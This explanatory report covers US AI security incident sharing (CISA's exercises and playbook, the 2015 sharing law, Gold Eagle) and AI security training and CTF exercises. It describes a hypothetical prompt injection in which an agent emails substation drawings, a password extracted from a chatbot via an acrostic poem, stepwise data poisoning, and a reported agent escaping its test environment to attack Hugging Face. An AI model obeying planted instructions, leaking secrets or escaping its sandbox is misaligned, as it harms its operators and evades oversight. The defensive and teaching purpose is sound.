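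None of the 13 was a bank, a hospital or a utility. For the second exercise, which Scale AI hosted later that year, CISA brought in infrastructure operators that were adding AI to their own systems. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, participants also tried out a draft playbook, a written procedure for sharing information about such incidents.

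CISA designed the exercises around incidents with several stages, which suits attacks on agents. A model's supplier may see strange queries, its customer may find files missing, and a cloud company may see traffic to an unfamiliar address, but none of them can reconstruct the attack alone.

CISA has put the scenarios online, but its announcements include little about what went wrong during the exercise. One participant's notes, *Thoughts*, are more useful. The participant thought CISA ran the exercise well and wanted more of them, but found "information sharing" too broad a problem to solve all at once. The participant recommends first asking what each organisation lacks. For example, a company that rents a model usually can't see the supplier's logs, and the supplier doesn't know what the customer's software did with the model's answers. They need a way to contact each other directly more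 than they need a mailing list.

The participant also thought security discussions spent too long on prevention, and that detecting and containing attacks would bring larger gains. Companies can only report attacks they notice, and Mink and colleagues found nobody who monitored a deployed model for attacks.

### The playbook

In January 2025 CISA published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which explains how JCDC's partners can report incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems and what CISA may do with the reports. According to CISA, about 150 specialists from government, industry and other countries contributed through the two exercises. CISA had first announced it as the "AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook", and some partners still used that name when it came out.

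Suppose a regional electricity company uses an agent to read contractors' maintenance reports and order spare parts. Staff discover that the agent has emailed drawings of three substations to an outside address because a contractor's report contained hidden instructions to do so. The agent reads PDF files through an extension from a small software company, and the extension passed the hidden text to the model without flagging it. Other utilities use the same extension.

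The company first contains the attack and saves the evidence, much as the lamp shop did. It then decides whether to tell CISA. The playbook has a checklist of details worth reporting. For this incident, a useful report would include:

- when the company noticed the leak, and how
- the model, the extension and the exact version of each
- the hidden text, and the address that received the drawings
- what the agent was allowed to do, and what it did
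- what the company has tried so far, and whether it worked

It would leave out the drawings themselves and customers' names. The 2015 law described below, which protects companies when they share such information, requires them to remove personal details unrelated to the threat.

Even the hidden text needs some care, because it is an instruction to a language model. If a recipient uses an agent to summarize incoming security bulletins, the agent might follow the instruction. Evidence from an ordinary attack, such as an internet address or the hash of a malicious file, is harmless to pass around. The company could send the hidden text in a separate, clearly labelled file for analysts to open by hand.

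The company also marks its report with a Traffic Light Protocol label, which sets how widely recipients may share it. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association, maintains the labels, and security teams in many countries use them.

| Label | Who may see the information | What might carry it in this case |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the people who receive it directly | A phone call about a suspected insider |
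| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | Details for the extension's maker |
| AMBER | The same people, and the organisation's clients who need it | The company's report to CISA |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public | A warning to other utilities |
| CLEAR | Anyone | A public notice once a fix exists |

An AMBER label lets CISA's analysts discuss the report among themselves and compare it with other reports. The extension's maker is neither a colleague nor a client, so CISA asks the electricity company before contacting the maker. CISA can then write a shorter warning that gives the hidden text, the outside address and the affected version without naming the victim. If the electricity company agrees to a GREEN label, CISA can send that warning to other utilities and JCDC's partners. A public notice can follow once the maker has released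 a new version.

The labels work by convention and are not contracts, though a recipient who forwards an AMBER report to a journalist will probably lose the trust of everyone in the group. Removing the victim's name may not hide its identity if only one company in the region buys parts through an agent.

The playbook describes what CISA may do, so a company has no guarantee that an analyst will call back. According to Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026), the agency has also lost more than 1,000 employees since President Trump returned to office, and in spring 2026 the administration proposed cutting its programmes by $700 million.

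### What the playbook leaves out

The playbook does not require anyone to report incidents, and it does not replace existing reporting duties. If the electricity company must notify a regulator or its customers, it must still do so even if it reports to CISA.

The playbook also covers security but not safety. If the agent had sent the drawings to the wrong contractor because it misread an address, with no attacker involved, the incident would fall outside its scope. This boundary is hard to apply because on Tuesday morning the company may not know whether there was an attacker.

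Attacks that only use AI, such as a phishing email written by a chatbot, are also a separate subject from attacks on AI systems, though participants did not always distinguish between them. After the exercise in Reston, IBM's Troy Bettencourt spoke of protecting organisations from "AI-based attacks".

### Why a company might keep quiet

*Thoughts*, written by a participant, suggests that companies may have enough channels for sharing but hold back because the risks seem greater than the benefits. A small calculation supports this. Suppose a report costs the electricity company $20,000 in engineers' and lawyers' time and saves each of nine other utilities $10,000. The others save $90,000 in total, while the company loses $20,000. If all ten utilities report one incident each, each spends $20,000 and saves $90,000. But a utility that never reports while the others do still saves $90,000 and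 spends nothing.

Legal protection can reduce the risks of reporting, but staying silent still has the same advantage, so groups that share information usually depend on members who know each other and notice who contributes.

Lawsuits are the risk companies raise most often. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists several protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act shields companies from liability when they monitor their own systems for security and when they disclose personal information related to a threat. Government bodies cannot release the shared information under freedom-of-information laws, and companies keep their trade-secret and legal privileges. Federal agencies may use what they receive only for security purposes. However, these protections concern the sharing itself, so the electricity company's report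 to CISA is no defence if a contractor sues the company for leaking its drawings.

The law also dates from before generative AI. On 20 November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that experts were concerned that uncertainty about liability makes companies reluctant to share information about AI tools. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) adds that the auditors thought the law's age made it harder to report threats specific to AI.

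Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, is less worried about the wording. He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that one could argue the existing definitions already cover much of what AI requires. He would still add terms such as "distillation attacks", a form of model extraction in which somebody trains a model on another model's answers. The queries in such an attack can look like those of an ordinary customer, so a company's lawyer might well hesitate over whether they count as threat information.

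Companies also stay silent about incidents because rivals might use the information. The participant pointed out that a group like JCDC.AI can contain a company's competitors, customers and suppliers. Four of the companies in Reston sold AI security to much the same buyers, and each would have liked to know whose product had failed. The 2015 law exempts the exchange of security information between companies from antitrust liability, so rivals may legally discuss an attack. But neither the law nor a coloured label can stop a salesperson from using what a colleague learned in that discussion. The participant thought membership of a single group was too crude a test of who should see what, and suggested more detailed rules for what to share and what to remove before sharing.

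Access is also unequal. JCDC's partners helped write the playbook and may receive a GREEN warning within hours. The lamp shop's owner can read the published playbook, as anyone can, but the shop is not a partner and will probably learn of an attack only when CISA makes it public. The second exercise included infrastructure operators, but still left out most of the companies that connect language models to their email.

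The participant raised a more basic doubt about whether an "AI security incident" differs enough from other incidents to need its own arrangements. On this view, AI is a technique that banks, hospitals and utilities use, and each sector's existing channels can adapt to it. This seems right for the channels themselves, since the same people need to know about the electricity company's leaked drawings whether an agent or a thief sent them. But the report has to contain details that older forms would not include, such as the full prompt and the model's version, and the recipient has to understand that no patch will remove the weakness. A sector group could handle attacks on AI well if it changed its form and trained the people who read the reports.

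### A law on short extensions

The act and the agency share the initials CISA, and Senator Gary Peters, who wants to renew the act, has accused Senator Rand Paul of confusing the two. Paul chairs the committee responsible for the law and has blocked a long-term renewal. He wants the renewal to ban federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

The law has therefore survived on short extensions, with two gaps.

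| Period | Status of the 2015 law |
|---|---|
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed |
| Until 30 January 2026 | Extended |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| Until 30 September 2026 | Extended |
| Until 11 December 2026 | Extended |

The February 2026 extension applied retroactively to the original expiry date, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), so Congress eventually covered the gaps. But a company deciding whether to report an attack in October 2025 could not be sure that Congress would do so.

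It is uncertain how much harm the gaps did. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* judged that the 2025 lapse had a limited effect on sharing. Daniel told Roll Call he hadn't seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. Both assessments are impressions rather than counts. If Daniel is right about newcomers, the uncertainty matters more for AI than for security in general, since many companies that build or connect AI systems have never belonged to a sharing group.

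A coalition of 35 business associations told Congress on 1 November 2026 that the speed of sharing depends on the legal certainty the cyber sharing law provides. The coalition asked negotiators to keep Section 1706 of the House's annual defence bill, which would extend the law to 2035. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the section would also add a definition of AI.

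In early December the 2015 law was still in force but due to expire in a week. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reports that on 3 December the Senate's majority leader, John Thune, took the first procedural step towards a bill that would fund the government and might include the defence bill. Negotiators had not released the text. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) describes fears among some lawmakers that the defence bill could fail for the first time in decades because of disputes over the war with Iran and the bill's cost. If the funding bill omitted an extension or missed the deadline, the 2015 law would lapse for a third time.

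### Gold Eagle handles a different problem

Most of the recent US news about AI and information sharing concerns Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House launched in July 2026. It deals with flaws that AI finds in software, not with attacks on AI systems. Advanced models can now find such flaws faster than maintainers can fix them, and several teams may spend money finding the same flaw. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June, called for a way to coordinate this work.

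The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage Gold Eagle, the White House's AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. AI developers and infrastructure operators can report flaws voluntarily. Gold Eagle then checks the reports, removes duplicates and passes valid ones to the software's makers through VINCE, a disclosure platform at Carnegie Mellon University that CISA already used. Developers of open-source models also take part, according to Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. The White House would not name the companies involved (Gold, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, 2026).

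Gold Eagle would be of little use to the electricity company. If an AI scanner found a coding error in the PDF extension, Gold Eagle could help get it fixed. But the hidden instruction in the contractor's report exploited the way language models read text. The extension may have contained no error, and Gold Eagle has no corrected version of the model to distribute.

Gold Eagle may make AI systems safer in the same way that it makes payroll systems safer, because AI systems also depend on ordinary software packages.

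Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reports that experts doubted the government's larger promises for Gold Eagle but thought it could help organisations decide what to patch first. Deciding which vulnerabilities to leave unpatched may be just as useful. Jay Gazlay, who manages vulnerabilities at CISA, said in late October that Gold Eagle was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, which an AI system would sort. MeriTalk's *CISA Official* quotes him as saying that "most vulnerabilities can be safely ignored", because attackers cannot reach them or would gain little from exploiting them.

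Gold Eagle also relies on the 2015 law. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) quotes a July letter in which industry associations called the programme "fundamentally at risk" without the law. The associations were campaigning for an extension, but a company that reports its own unpatched flaws has an obvious reason to want legal protection.

### Other plans in Washington

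Most large sectors have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), through which their organisations exchange threat information. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked the Department of Homeland Security to set up an AI-ISAC that would share information about threats to AI security across all critical infrastructure.

A private organisation then opened under the same name. AI-ISAC's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) announced a body that covers both threats to AI and malicious uses of it, based in Florida at an existing association for information-sharing groups. The launch does not mean the government has carried out its own plan. A company invited by an "AI-ISAC" should check which organisation sent the invitation and which legal protections apply to anything it shares.

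In October 2026 the council of federal chief information security officers formed a working group on AI security governance. MeriTalk's *Federal CISO* reports that the group will develop a framework for governing AI systems and consider how officials can use AI to make faster decisions, so its work covers both securing AI and using AI for security. The council was also preparing its second government-wide tabletop exercise. The exercise's stated purpose is to coordinate the response to incidents in general, and an attack on an AI agent would be a suitable scenario.

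The president's AI task force met on 12 November and discussed national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents and share security information. Members also considered how infrastructure operators could report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The 2015 law already offers part of that protection, but Congress must keep renewing it.

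CNA also gives the best recent reason to doubt that voluntary reporting is enough. After an OpenAI agent left its test environment in summer 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, OpenAI and other developers disclosed further cases, often weeks or months late and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. These were attacks by AI systems rather than on them, but developers that delay reporting their own agents' attacks might also delay reporting stolen weights or poisoned data.

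The United States is preparing a mandatory scheme. A separate law on incident reporting requires CISA to write a rule that will make infrastructure operators report serious cyber incidents. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline, and Bureaucracy Times reports that the rule has been under White House review since 1 October 2026. The rule would cover an attack through an agent only if the consequences were serious enough.

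### Other places to take a report

A company that distrusts the government can report AI incidents to MITRE, the non-profit behind the ATLAS catalogue. In October 2024 MITRE opened an AI incident-sharing scheme that grew out of its work with industry on the catalogue. An organisation describes an attack or accident involving an AI system, and MITRE removes identifying details and shares the report with participating organisations. MITRE already ran a similar scheme for aviation, in which airlines pool safety data without identifying themselves to one another.

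Anonymity addresses the objection about rivals better than a coloured label does, because competitors can't misuse a company's name if they never see it. But it also makes a report harder to check or follow up. If another utility recognised the outside address in the electricity company's report, for example, it would have to send any questions through MITRE. Unlike this scheme, ATLAS publishes its case studies for everyone.

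Banks have the most established sector group, the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC). It began in 1999, and its members already exchange warnings about fraud and intrusions. In February 2024 its AI risk working group published six papers, including one on attacks against machine-learning systems and the controls that apply to them, and others on using AI in defence and choosing suppliers of generative AI. A bank's analyst can therefore read about poisoning from the same group that sends the daily fraud alerts. This is close to the Reston participant's suggestion of leaving AI to each field's existing structures.

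Wider groups also exist, but they mostly prepare for attackers who use AI. The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, which has nearly 50 large companies and keeps in touch with the ISACs, added chief executives from six more sectors in November 2026 and published advice for executives the same day on the AI-driven rise in threats.

The European Union, by contrast, has made some reports compulsory. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice, which sets reporting deadlines, including five days for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model's weights. But the reports go to a regulator and not to other companies, so a rival with the same weakness may learn nothing from them. The duty also falls on the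 model's developer, and would not apply to an electricity company that rents a model and connects it to email.

### Whether anyone became more aware

CISA said one aim of the playbook was to raise awareness of AI security risks. The published evidence that it did so is attendance figures and praise. More than 50 people came to the first exercise, about 150 took part across both, and company representatives praised the work in terms such as "critical", "essential" and "a major step forward". Most of them work for businesses that benefit from good relations with CISA or from greater concern about AI security. The independent notes in *Thoughts* are more credible because they mix praise with doubts, but they are one person's opinion.

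Supporters of the 2015 law point to its results in ordinary security. Wiley Rein credits it with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that broke into US telephone networks. Companies and the FBI worked together to contain the intruders and sent information to 80 other countries. This is good evidence that sharing can help once people have recognised an attack, but we can learn little from it about whether a bulletin on prompt injection improves a web engineer's understanding of the problem.

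The exercises could not have directly closed much of the awareness gap, because the participants already knew the subject. The people CISA quoted after the exercise in Reston included Hyrum Anderson of Robust Intelligence, who had helped write *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*.

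## Courses, certifications and skill frameworks

CISA's exercises mostly brought together people who already understood attacks on AI. Security engineers who don't can take a course, but of the many courses that now have both "AI" and "security" in the title, some teach how to secure AI and others teach how to use AI for security. Surveys can mix the two as well. NIST's *Shaping the Future of the Cyber Workforce in the Age of AI* (2026), a set of webinar slides, reports a 2025 survey by ISC2, a professional body for security staff. AI was the skill that respondents' teams most often needed (41%), but that could mean either subject.

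### What a security engineer needs to add

An experienced security engineer can write a threat model, restrict access and read logs. To review AI systems, she also needs enough machine learning to follow a training pipeline, but not to design one. She should be able to find out where the training data came from, who could have changed it, and whether the weights on the server are the ones the team tested. She needs to know the main attacks and what each requires of the attacker, because a control that stops poisoning may do nothing against evasion.

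Testing AI systems requires new habits because the result depends on how strong an attack the tester uses. Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Literacy*, trained a small image classifier with 79.3% accuracy on ordinary test images. They then attacked it by changing each pixel by at most 2/255 of its range. Accuracy fell to 19.7% under the one-step Fast Gradient Sign Method and to 8.1% under ten steps of Projected Gradient Descent. A supplier could truthfully advertise either number, so an engineer has to ask which attack produced it.

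She also needs some data governance, which means deciding who owns each dataset, who may change it and when to delete it. Security engineers mostly think of data as something to keep secret. But deleting data doesn't remove what a trained model has learned from it, so they also have to ask what the model learned. Harper College (2024) published a draft list of college teaching units with a separate unit on preparing data, which included ownership and integrity. The current list has no unit of that name, so colleges have to cover the subject elsewhere.

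How much mathematics she needs depends on the job.

| Job | Mathematics | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing an application that rents its model | Percentages and basic probability | Working out what 300 failed attacks rule out |
| Overseeing data and privacy | Basic probability and exponents | Seeing that a privacy budget of 19.61 guarantees almost nothing |
| Testing a model the company trained itself | Vectors, matrices and derivatives | Using a gradient to find an input that fools the model |
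| Designing new defences | Optimisation, statistics and proofs | Proving how large a change a classifier can withstand |

### The NICE framework

NIST maintains the NICE Workforce Framework for Cybersecurity, a shared vocabulary for describing security jobs. It lists tasks and the knowledge and skills people need to do them. A work role, such as cybercrime investigation, describes one kind of job. A competency area contains only knowledge and skills and can apply to many roles (Prebil, 2024, *Incorporating AI Tasks, Knowledge, and Skills in the NICE Framework*). For example, a systems tester and a privacy officer might both need the AI Security competency area.

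NIST added the AI Security area in March 2024 with only a title, an identifier and a description. In June 2025, NIST's *Proposed NICE Framework Updates for Public Comment* (2025) invited comments on a draft list of statements. The final list followed in December, with 70 knowledge statements and 20 skill statements, according to NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025). NIST wrote 38 of these 90 statements for the area, so the other 52 were already in the framework. This reuse fits the earlier point that much ordinary security practice carries over to AI, though the counts don't show which statements are general.

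NIST changed the description at the same time. The earlier version, reproduced by CISA, covered securing AI against cyberattacks, containing it, and countering threats from AI or its users. The new one describes somebody who can understand AI systems and "use them in a secure manner that maximizes AI's benefits". Employees who can use a chatbot without leaking customer records seem to meet part of that description, but they may not know how to protect the chatbot from an attacker. An employer who wants people who can protect AI systems should choose individual statements instead of asking for "AI Security".

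Prebil had described a clearer division, in which the competency area would cover the security of AI and new statements across the framework would cover the use of AI for security. NIST later promised in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Cybersecurity Workforce* to add both subjects to work roles. NIST's *Change Logs* list no new work role for AI security through the April 2026 edition, which added one for supply-chain risk. The statement in NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026) that this edition also revised the AI Security area appears to be left over from the previous edition.

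### From a framework to a job and a syllabus

Suppose the lamp shop wants to hire someone to review its agents. The AI Security area contains no tasks, so the shop writes its own, such as "check every agent's permissions before release". It then selects the knowledge and skills the task requires. One existing NICE skill, "evaluating supplier trustworthiness", could for this job mean checking whether the model's supplier offers fixed, dated versions and tells customers about changes. The shop puts that in the job advertisement and asks candidates about it at interview.

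A teacher can turn the same skill into a learning outcome that students can demonstrate, such as "given a supplier's contract and release notes, identify which changes could invalidate earlier security tests". The teacher then adds a lesson, an exercise and a way to mark it. This is hard to do with a vague skill statement. In December 2025 NIST removed "skill in implementing countermeasures" from the framework as overly broad.

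US colleges follow a more formal process. The National Security Agency (NSA) runs the National Centers of Academic Excellence in Cybersecurity (NCAE-C), which recognises colleges that teach cybersecurity. *CyberAI*, by Kaza, Taylor and colleagues, describes two NCAE-C programmes: SecureAI, which teaches the security of AI, and AICyber, which teaches the use of AI for security. Both consist of knowledge units, each a list of topics and learning outcomes, and colleges must tie the outcomes of a whole programme to work roles in NICE or its military counterpart. Under NCAE-C's *CyberAI PoS Validation Requirements*, a college must pass a checklist and then submit evidence, including syllabuses, laboratory exercises and students' work.

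Both programmes include basic mathematics, but only SecureAI requires a unit called "Advanced Math for AI". SecureAI's core also includes deep learning and adversarial learning, while AICyber's core consists of networking, network defence and AI for security assessment. According to NIST, ten colleges were approved for AICyber and three for SecureAI by July 2026, with one college approved for both.

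The difference already existed in the 2025 pilot, when 12 colleges applied for AICyber and four for SecureAI. A security graduate of these programmes is therefore more likely to have learned to use AI than to protect it. Kaza and colleagues mention a shortage of teachers who know both fields and the difficulty of providing labs for adversarial testing.

### The main courses

The SANS Institute, the training company that helped found MOSAIC, now links its AI courses to six certificates from its affiliate GIAC, which runs the examinations. Infosec, another training company, prepares people for certificates from two professional associations, CompTIA and ISACA. Infosec's *AI cybersecurity training for professionals and teams* groups these certificates by whether they cover using AI, securing it or governing it. The table also includes a certificate from the training company Practical DevSecOps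 and two university options.

| Course or certificate | Mainly teaches | Content |
|---|---|---|
| SANS SEC545 | Security of AI | Applications built on language models, including agents |
| SANS SEC536 | Security of AI | Penetration testing of AI systems |
| SANS SEC535 | Use of AI for attacks | Offensive AI tools and techniques |
| SANS SEC595 | Use of AI for security | Building models that detect threats |
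| CompTIA SecAI+ | Use of AI for security, according to Infosec | AI in everyday security work |
| ISACA AAISM | Governance of AI, according to Infosec | Policy and oversight, for security leaders |
| Practical DevSecOps CAISP | Security of AI | Language-model risks, supply chain and threat models |
| UC Riverside Extension | Security of AI | Attacks on models, defences and explainable AI |
| CyberAI modules on CLARK | Security and governance of AI | AI security, privacy, ethics and governance |

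The SANS Institute's *SEC545* is for engineers who secure applications built on language models. It takes five days with an instructor or 30 hours of self-study, and includes 20 practical exercises. Students poison a document store, attack MCP servers and deal with malicious model files. Part of the last day covers using AI to investigate incidents. SANS expects students to know basic Linux, version control, containers and Amazon's cloud services, but lists no mathematics. The syllabus has no session on evasion, model extraction or membership inference, so the course suits a company that builds applications on a language model better than a bank that trains its own fraud detector.

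SEC545 leads to the GIAC AI Platform Security certificate (GAIPS). According to GIAC's *GAIPS Beta FAQs*, the trial examination was supervised and lasted two hours, with multiple-choice questions and practical tasks. Candidates could consult their notes. GIAC planned to sell the examination without the course from 28 July 2026.

The training company Practical DevSecOps estimates that SEC545 and its examination together cost more than $8,000–9,000. This estimate calls for some caution because the company sells a competing certificate and describes the GIAC examination as multiple-choice, which contradicts GIAC's account. The company's *Certified AI Security Professional (CAISP)* has seven chapters, 60 days of access to practice systems and a practical examination. It covers the OWASP list for language-model applications and MITRE ATLAS.

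SANS Institute's *SEC595* takes six days or 36 hours and has 30 practical exercises, which fill more than 70% of class time. Applicants need to have written at least a few Python scripts, and pre-calculus mathematics helps but isn't required. Students build phishing filters and programs that detect unusual network traffic, and train a neural network to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots. The course leads to the GIAC Machine Learning Engineer certificate (GMLE).

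SEC595 also explains gradient descent and overfitting, so a graduate should be able to follow a training pipeline. But the syllabus has no session on protecting the models that students build, so a graduate could train a good phishing detector and not know that an attacker can get past it by blurring a logo.

There is less information about two of the other SANS courses. SANS Institute's *SEC536*, *Adversarial AI: Penetration Testing AI Systems*, is about attacking AI systems to test their security, as its title makes clear. It is easy to confuse with SEC535, *Offensive AI: Attack Tools and Techniques*, which is about using AI to carry out attacks.

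Infosec recommends CompTIA's SecAI+ certificate to security staff who are new to AI, as a step after the entry-level Security+. This recommendation is only a rough guide, and people who need to secure AI systems can better judge the certificate by comparing CompTIA's exam objectives with the attacks they expect to face.

UC Riverside estimated tuition of $950 for its online course on adversarial machine learning in the first half of 2026. People without a training budget can download the CyberAI project's modules from CLARK, an online library of teaching materials. NIST's slides list no charge for the modules.

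### Whom to train

A company can teach machine learning to its security engineers or security to its ML practitioners. Security engineers already know how to restrict permissions, investigate incidents and think about what an attacker wants. They can also review a model more independently than the people who built it. But their experience can mislead them, as the comparison with SQL injection showed.

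ML practitioners know where a model's data came from and how the model normally behaves, and they can retrain it. They are also present while a design is still easy to change. The US Department of Defense's workforce framework partly follows the approach of building security knowledge into AI roles. It makes knowledge of AI security risks a core requirement for AI adoption specialists, AI innovation leaders, and AI risk and ethics specialists. But ML practitioners also need time to apply what a course teaches, and several of Mink and colleagues' participants lacked it.

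SecureAI's 13 required knowledge units and one optional unit give a rough idea of how much ML practitioners and security engineers each have to learn. If both groups already know three of the required units (basic programming, basic mathematics and computer science), each has ten left to consider. ML practitioners probably also know AI fundamentals, machine-learning fundamentals, machine-learning algorithms, deep learning and advanced mathematics. That leaves them five units: cybersecurity fundamentals, IT systems, AI governance, securing the AI lifecycle, and adversarial learning. Security engineers already know cybersecurity fundamentals and IT systems, so they have eight left.

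By this count, ML practitioners have less to learn, but the units aren't equal. A unit on cybersecurity fundamentals can't replace years of handling incidents. A security engineer who reviews applications built on rented models can also skip most of the advanced mathematics, machine-learning algorithms and deep learning, which leaves her with five units as well.

Whom a company should train first depends on where it can reduce the harm. The lamp shop rents its model and relies mainly on limits in ordinary code, so it should start with a security engineer. A bank with its own fraud detector needs people who can examine the training data and repair the model, so it should start with its ML practitioners and have a security engineer check their work. GIAC lists both groups as candidates for GAIPS, and an ML practitioner may already know more than some security analysts about the containers and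 software pipelines that SEC545 students are expected to understand.

### What a certificate shows

A certificate shows that someone passed a particular examination on a particular date, but providers claim it shows more. SANS Institute quotes Jeremy Rabson, its director of content and certifications, as saying that the new certificates show people "can actually secure" AI. SANS supports this claim partly by pointing to its practical examinations, which are probably better evidence than multiple choice because candidates have to do something with a working system. But an examiner has already decided what the problem is, whereas nobody told the engineer at the lamp shop that staff notes might contain a customer's hidden instruction.

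The providers support their claims mostly with testimonials and customer numbers. Infosec says 70% of the Fortune 500 work with it, and Practical DevSecOps advertises more than 12,500 learners. SANS Institute's *SEC595* quotes a certificate holder who credits SANS courses and GIAC examinations with getting them a "dream role". None of this shows whether certification helps engineers find more weaknesses or prevent more attacks. People who pay for a difficult course, or persuade an employer to pay, may already have been better engineers.

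An employer would also need to know how often weak candidates pass. Suppose 30% of candidates can do the job, and 90% of those pass. If 40% of the others pass too, the share of certificate holders who can do the job is

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 49%

If only 10% of the weak candidates pass a harder practical exam, the share rises to 79%. These numbers are invented, and finding the real ones would require a separate measure of who can do the job. Yocam and colleagues write that nobody has built a public dataset to measure AI security literacy, so frameworks are "asserted first and validated later, if at all". They were writing about schools, but examiners have the same difficulty showing that a professional certificate predicts good work.

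An employer could give its staff the design test suggested earlier, once before a course and again a few months afterwards with a different agent. Half the staff should get the two designs in the opposite order, in case one is easier. The marker shouldn't know which answers came before the course. Colleagues still waiting to take the course should do both tests too, to show how much people improve without it.

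### Keeping a syllabus current

Even a good examination becomes a worse guide as attacks change. SEC545 seems to have begun as a one-day course, as an early edition of SANS Institute's *SEC545 Brochure* describes it. Another edition lists it as three days. SANS Institute's *5-day BETA SEC545* announced a trial of a five-day version, which ran in February 2026. The five-day version added practical work on agents' connections to tools, among other subjects. People who took the one-day and five-day versions can list the same course number on a CV, so an employer should ask when a candidate took the course.

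SANS can cover new attacks by rewriting the whole course, but earlier students don't automatically learn the additions. GIAC addresses this by requiring certificate holders to renew, either by earning 36 credits for further training while their certificate is active or by retaking the examination. The examination tests current material, but the training that earns credits may not cover it. SEC595 alone carries 36 credits, so someone could apparently renew a certificate in protecting AI by taking a course that mainly teaches how to use AI for security.

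Public bodies have a harder problem because they have to consult more people. NIST took 21 months to get from a title for its AI Security area to a list of statements. The CyberAI units took under five months to write, with help from AI drafting tools and comments from more than 200 people. They were then revised using feedback from NSA experts and the pilot colleges. Colleges have to renew their alignment with the units only every five years, which is longer than it took agents to go from a novelty to a main target.

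Kaza and colleagues point out that basic mathematics and computer science change much more slowly than AI. Course designers can therefore make trust boundaries, least privilege and success rates the permanent part of a course and put exercises on particular products in separate modules that teachers can replace. SEC545's exercises use products such as Airflow and Amazon's SageMaker and Bedrock, so students learn on tools they may meet at work, but SANS has to rewrite exercises whenever those tools change.

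## Learning by attacking practice systems

Practical exercises take up much of the courses described above, but engineers can also attack practice systems without taking a course. Some of these systems are online games, and others come from competitions with hundreds or thousands of participants. The organisers have published a lot about how people attack models and much less about what people learn by doing it.

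### How a capture-the-flag exercise teaches

In a capture-the-flag exercise (CTF), players try to obtain a hidden token, or "flag", which is usually a short string of characters. Suppose the practice system is a chatbot whose system prompt contains a password, which is the flag, and an instruction never to reveal it. A player asks for the password, and the chatbot refuses. The player then asks for a poem whose lines begin with the letters of the password, and the chatbot writes one. The player types the letters into the scoring page, which accepts them immediately.

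This suits beginners because the system is small enough to understand in an afternoon, and the organisers have given permission to attack it. The player can try an idea, see the result within seconds and try another. Afterwards somebody explains the flaw. In this case, a filter looked for the password but not for its letters at the start of each line of the poem. A player who skips the explanation may remember the poem but miss the more useful lesson that nobody should have put the password in the prompt.

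A poisoning exercise takes more steps because the player has to change what the model learns. Kakkad and colleagues, whose survey of professionals appeared earlier, also built such an exercise around a bakery's chatbot. The chatbot works out which product a customer wants and retrains on the messages it receives. The player, who is secretly working for a rival, has to stop it from recognising orders for the bakery's best-selling cookie. In general terms, the attack goes like this:

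1. Send an ordinary order and note which product the chatbot chooses and how confident it is.
2. Study the training data to see which words the chatbot connects with the cookie.
3. Send messages that connect those words with another product.
4. Repeat the ordinary order after retraining and check whether the chatbot's confidence has fallen.
5. Adjust the messages until the chatbot chooses the wrong product and the flag appears.

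A teacher can then ask where the bakery should have stopped the attack. Staff could have reviewed new messages before the chatbot trained on them, or tested each retrained model on a fixed set of orders before customers used it.

### Fifteen students, two challenges

Kakkad and colleagues tested two challenges with 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University, 11 of them master's students. Ten specialised in information security and two in AI. The researchers had asked for "security or CTF enthusiasts", and 14 of the 15 had used a CTF platform before. Nine said they had learned about web attacks on such a platform, but only one said they had learned anything about adversarial machine learning that way.

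Each student received $50 for a one-hour session, with 15 minutes for each of two challenges and 30 minutes for questions. In the first challenge, students typed in sentences to train a small text classifier, with no attack involved, until it sorted six test sentences with more than 80% confidence. Twelve of the 15 students succeeded. Nobody solved the second challenge, the poisoning exercise. Eight students still thought 15 minutes was long enough, so the group may have needed something besides extra time.

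The students rated four statements before and after the challenges.

| Statement | Change afterwards |
|---|---|
| Machine learning is interesting and I would like to learn more about it | None |
| CTFs are a good way to learn security concepts | Slightly less agreement |
| CTFs are a good way to learn other concepts, such as machine learning | More agreement |
| Machine learning and security are not correlated | More disagreement |

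The last two changes are the encouraging ones, but they are changes in attitude. The researchers did not test whether students could recognise or prevent a poisoning attack, either that day or later. They also had no control group, so reading a good article for an hour might have changed the same opinions. In a group of 15, one changed answer moves the result by almost seven percentage points, and students may give kinder answers to researchers who have just presented their own work. Since nobody completed the poisoning attack, the study can't show what completing one teaches.

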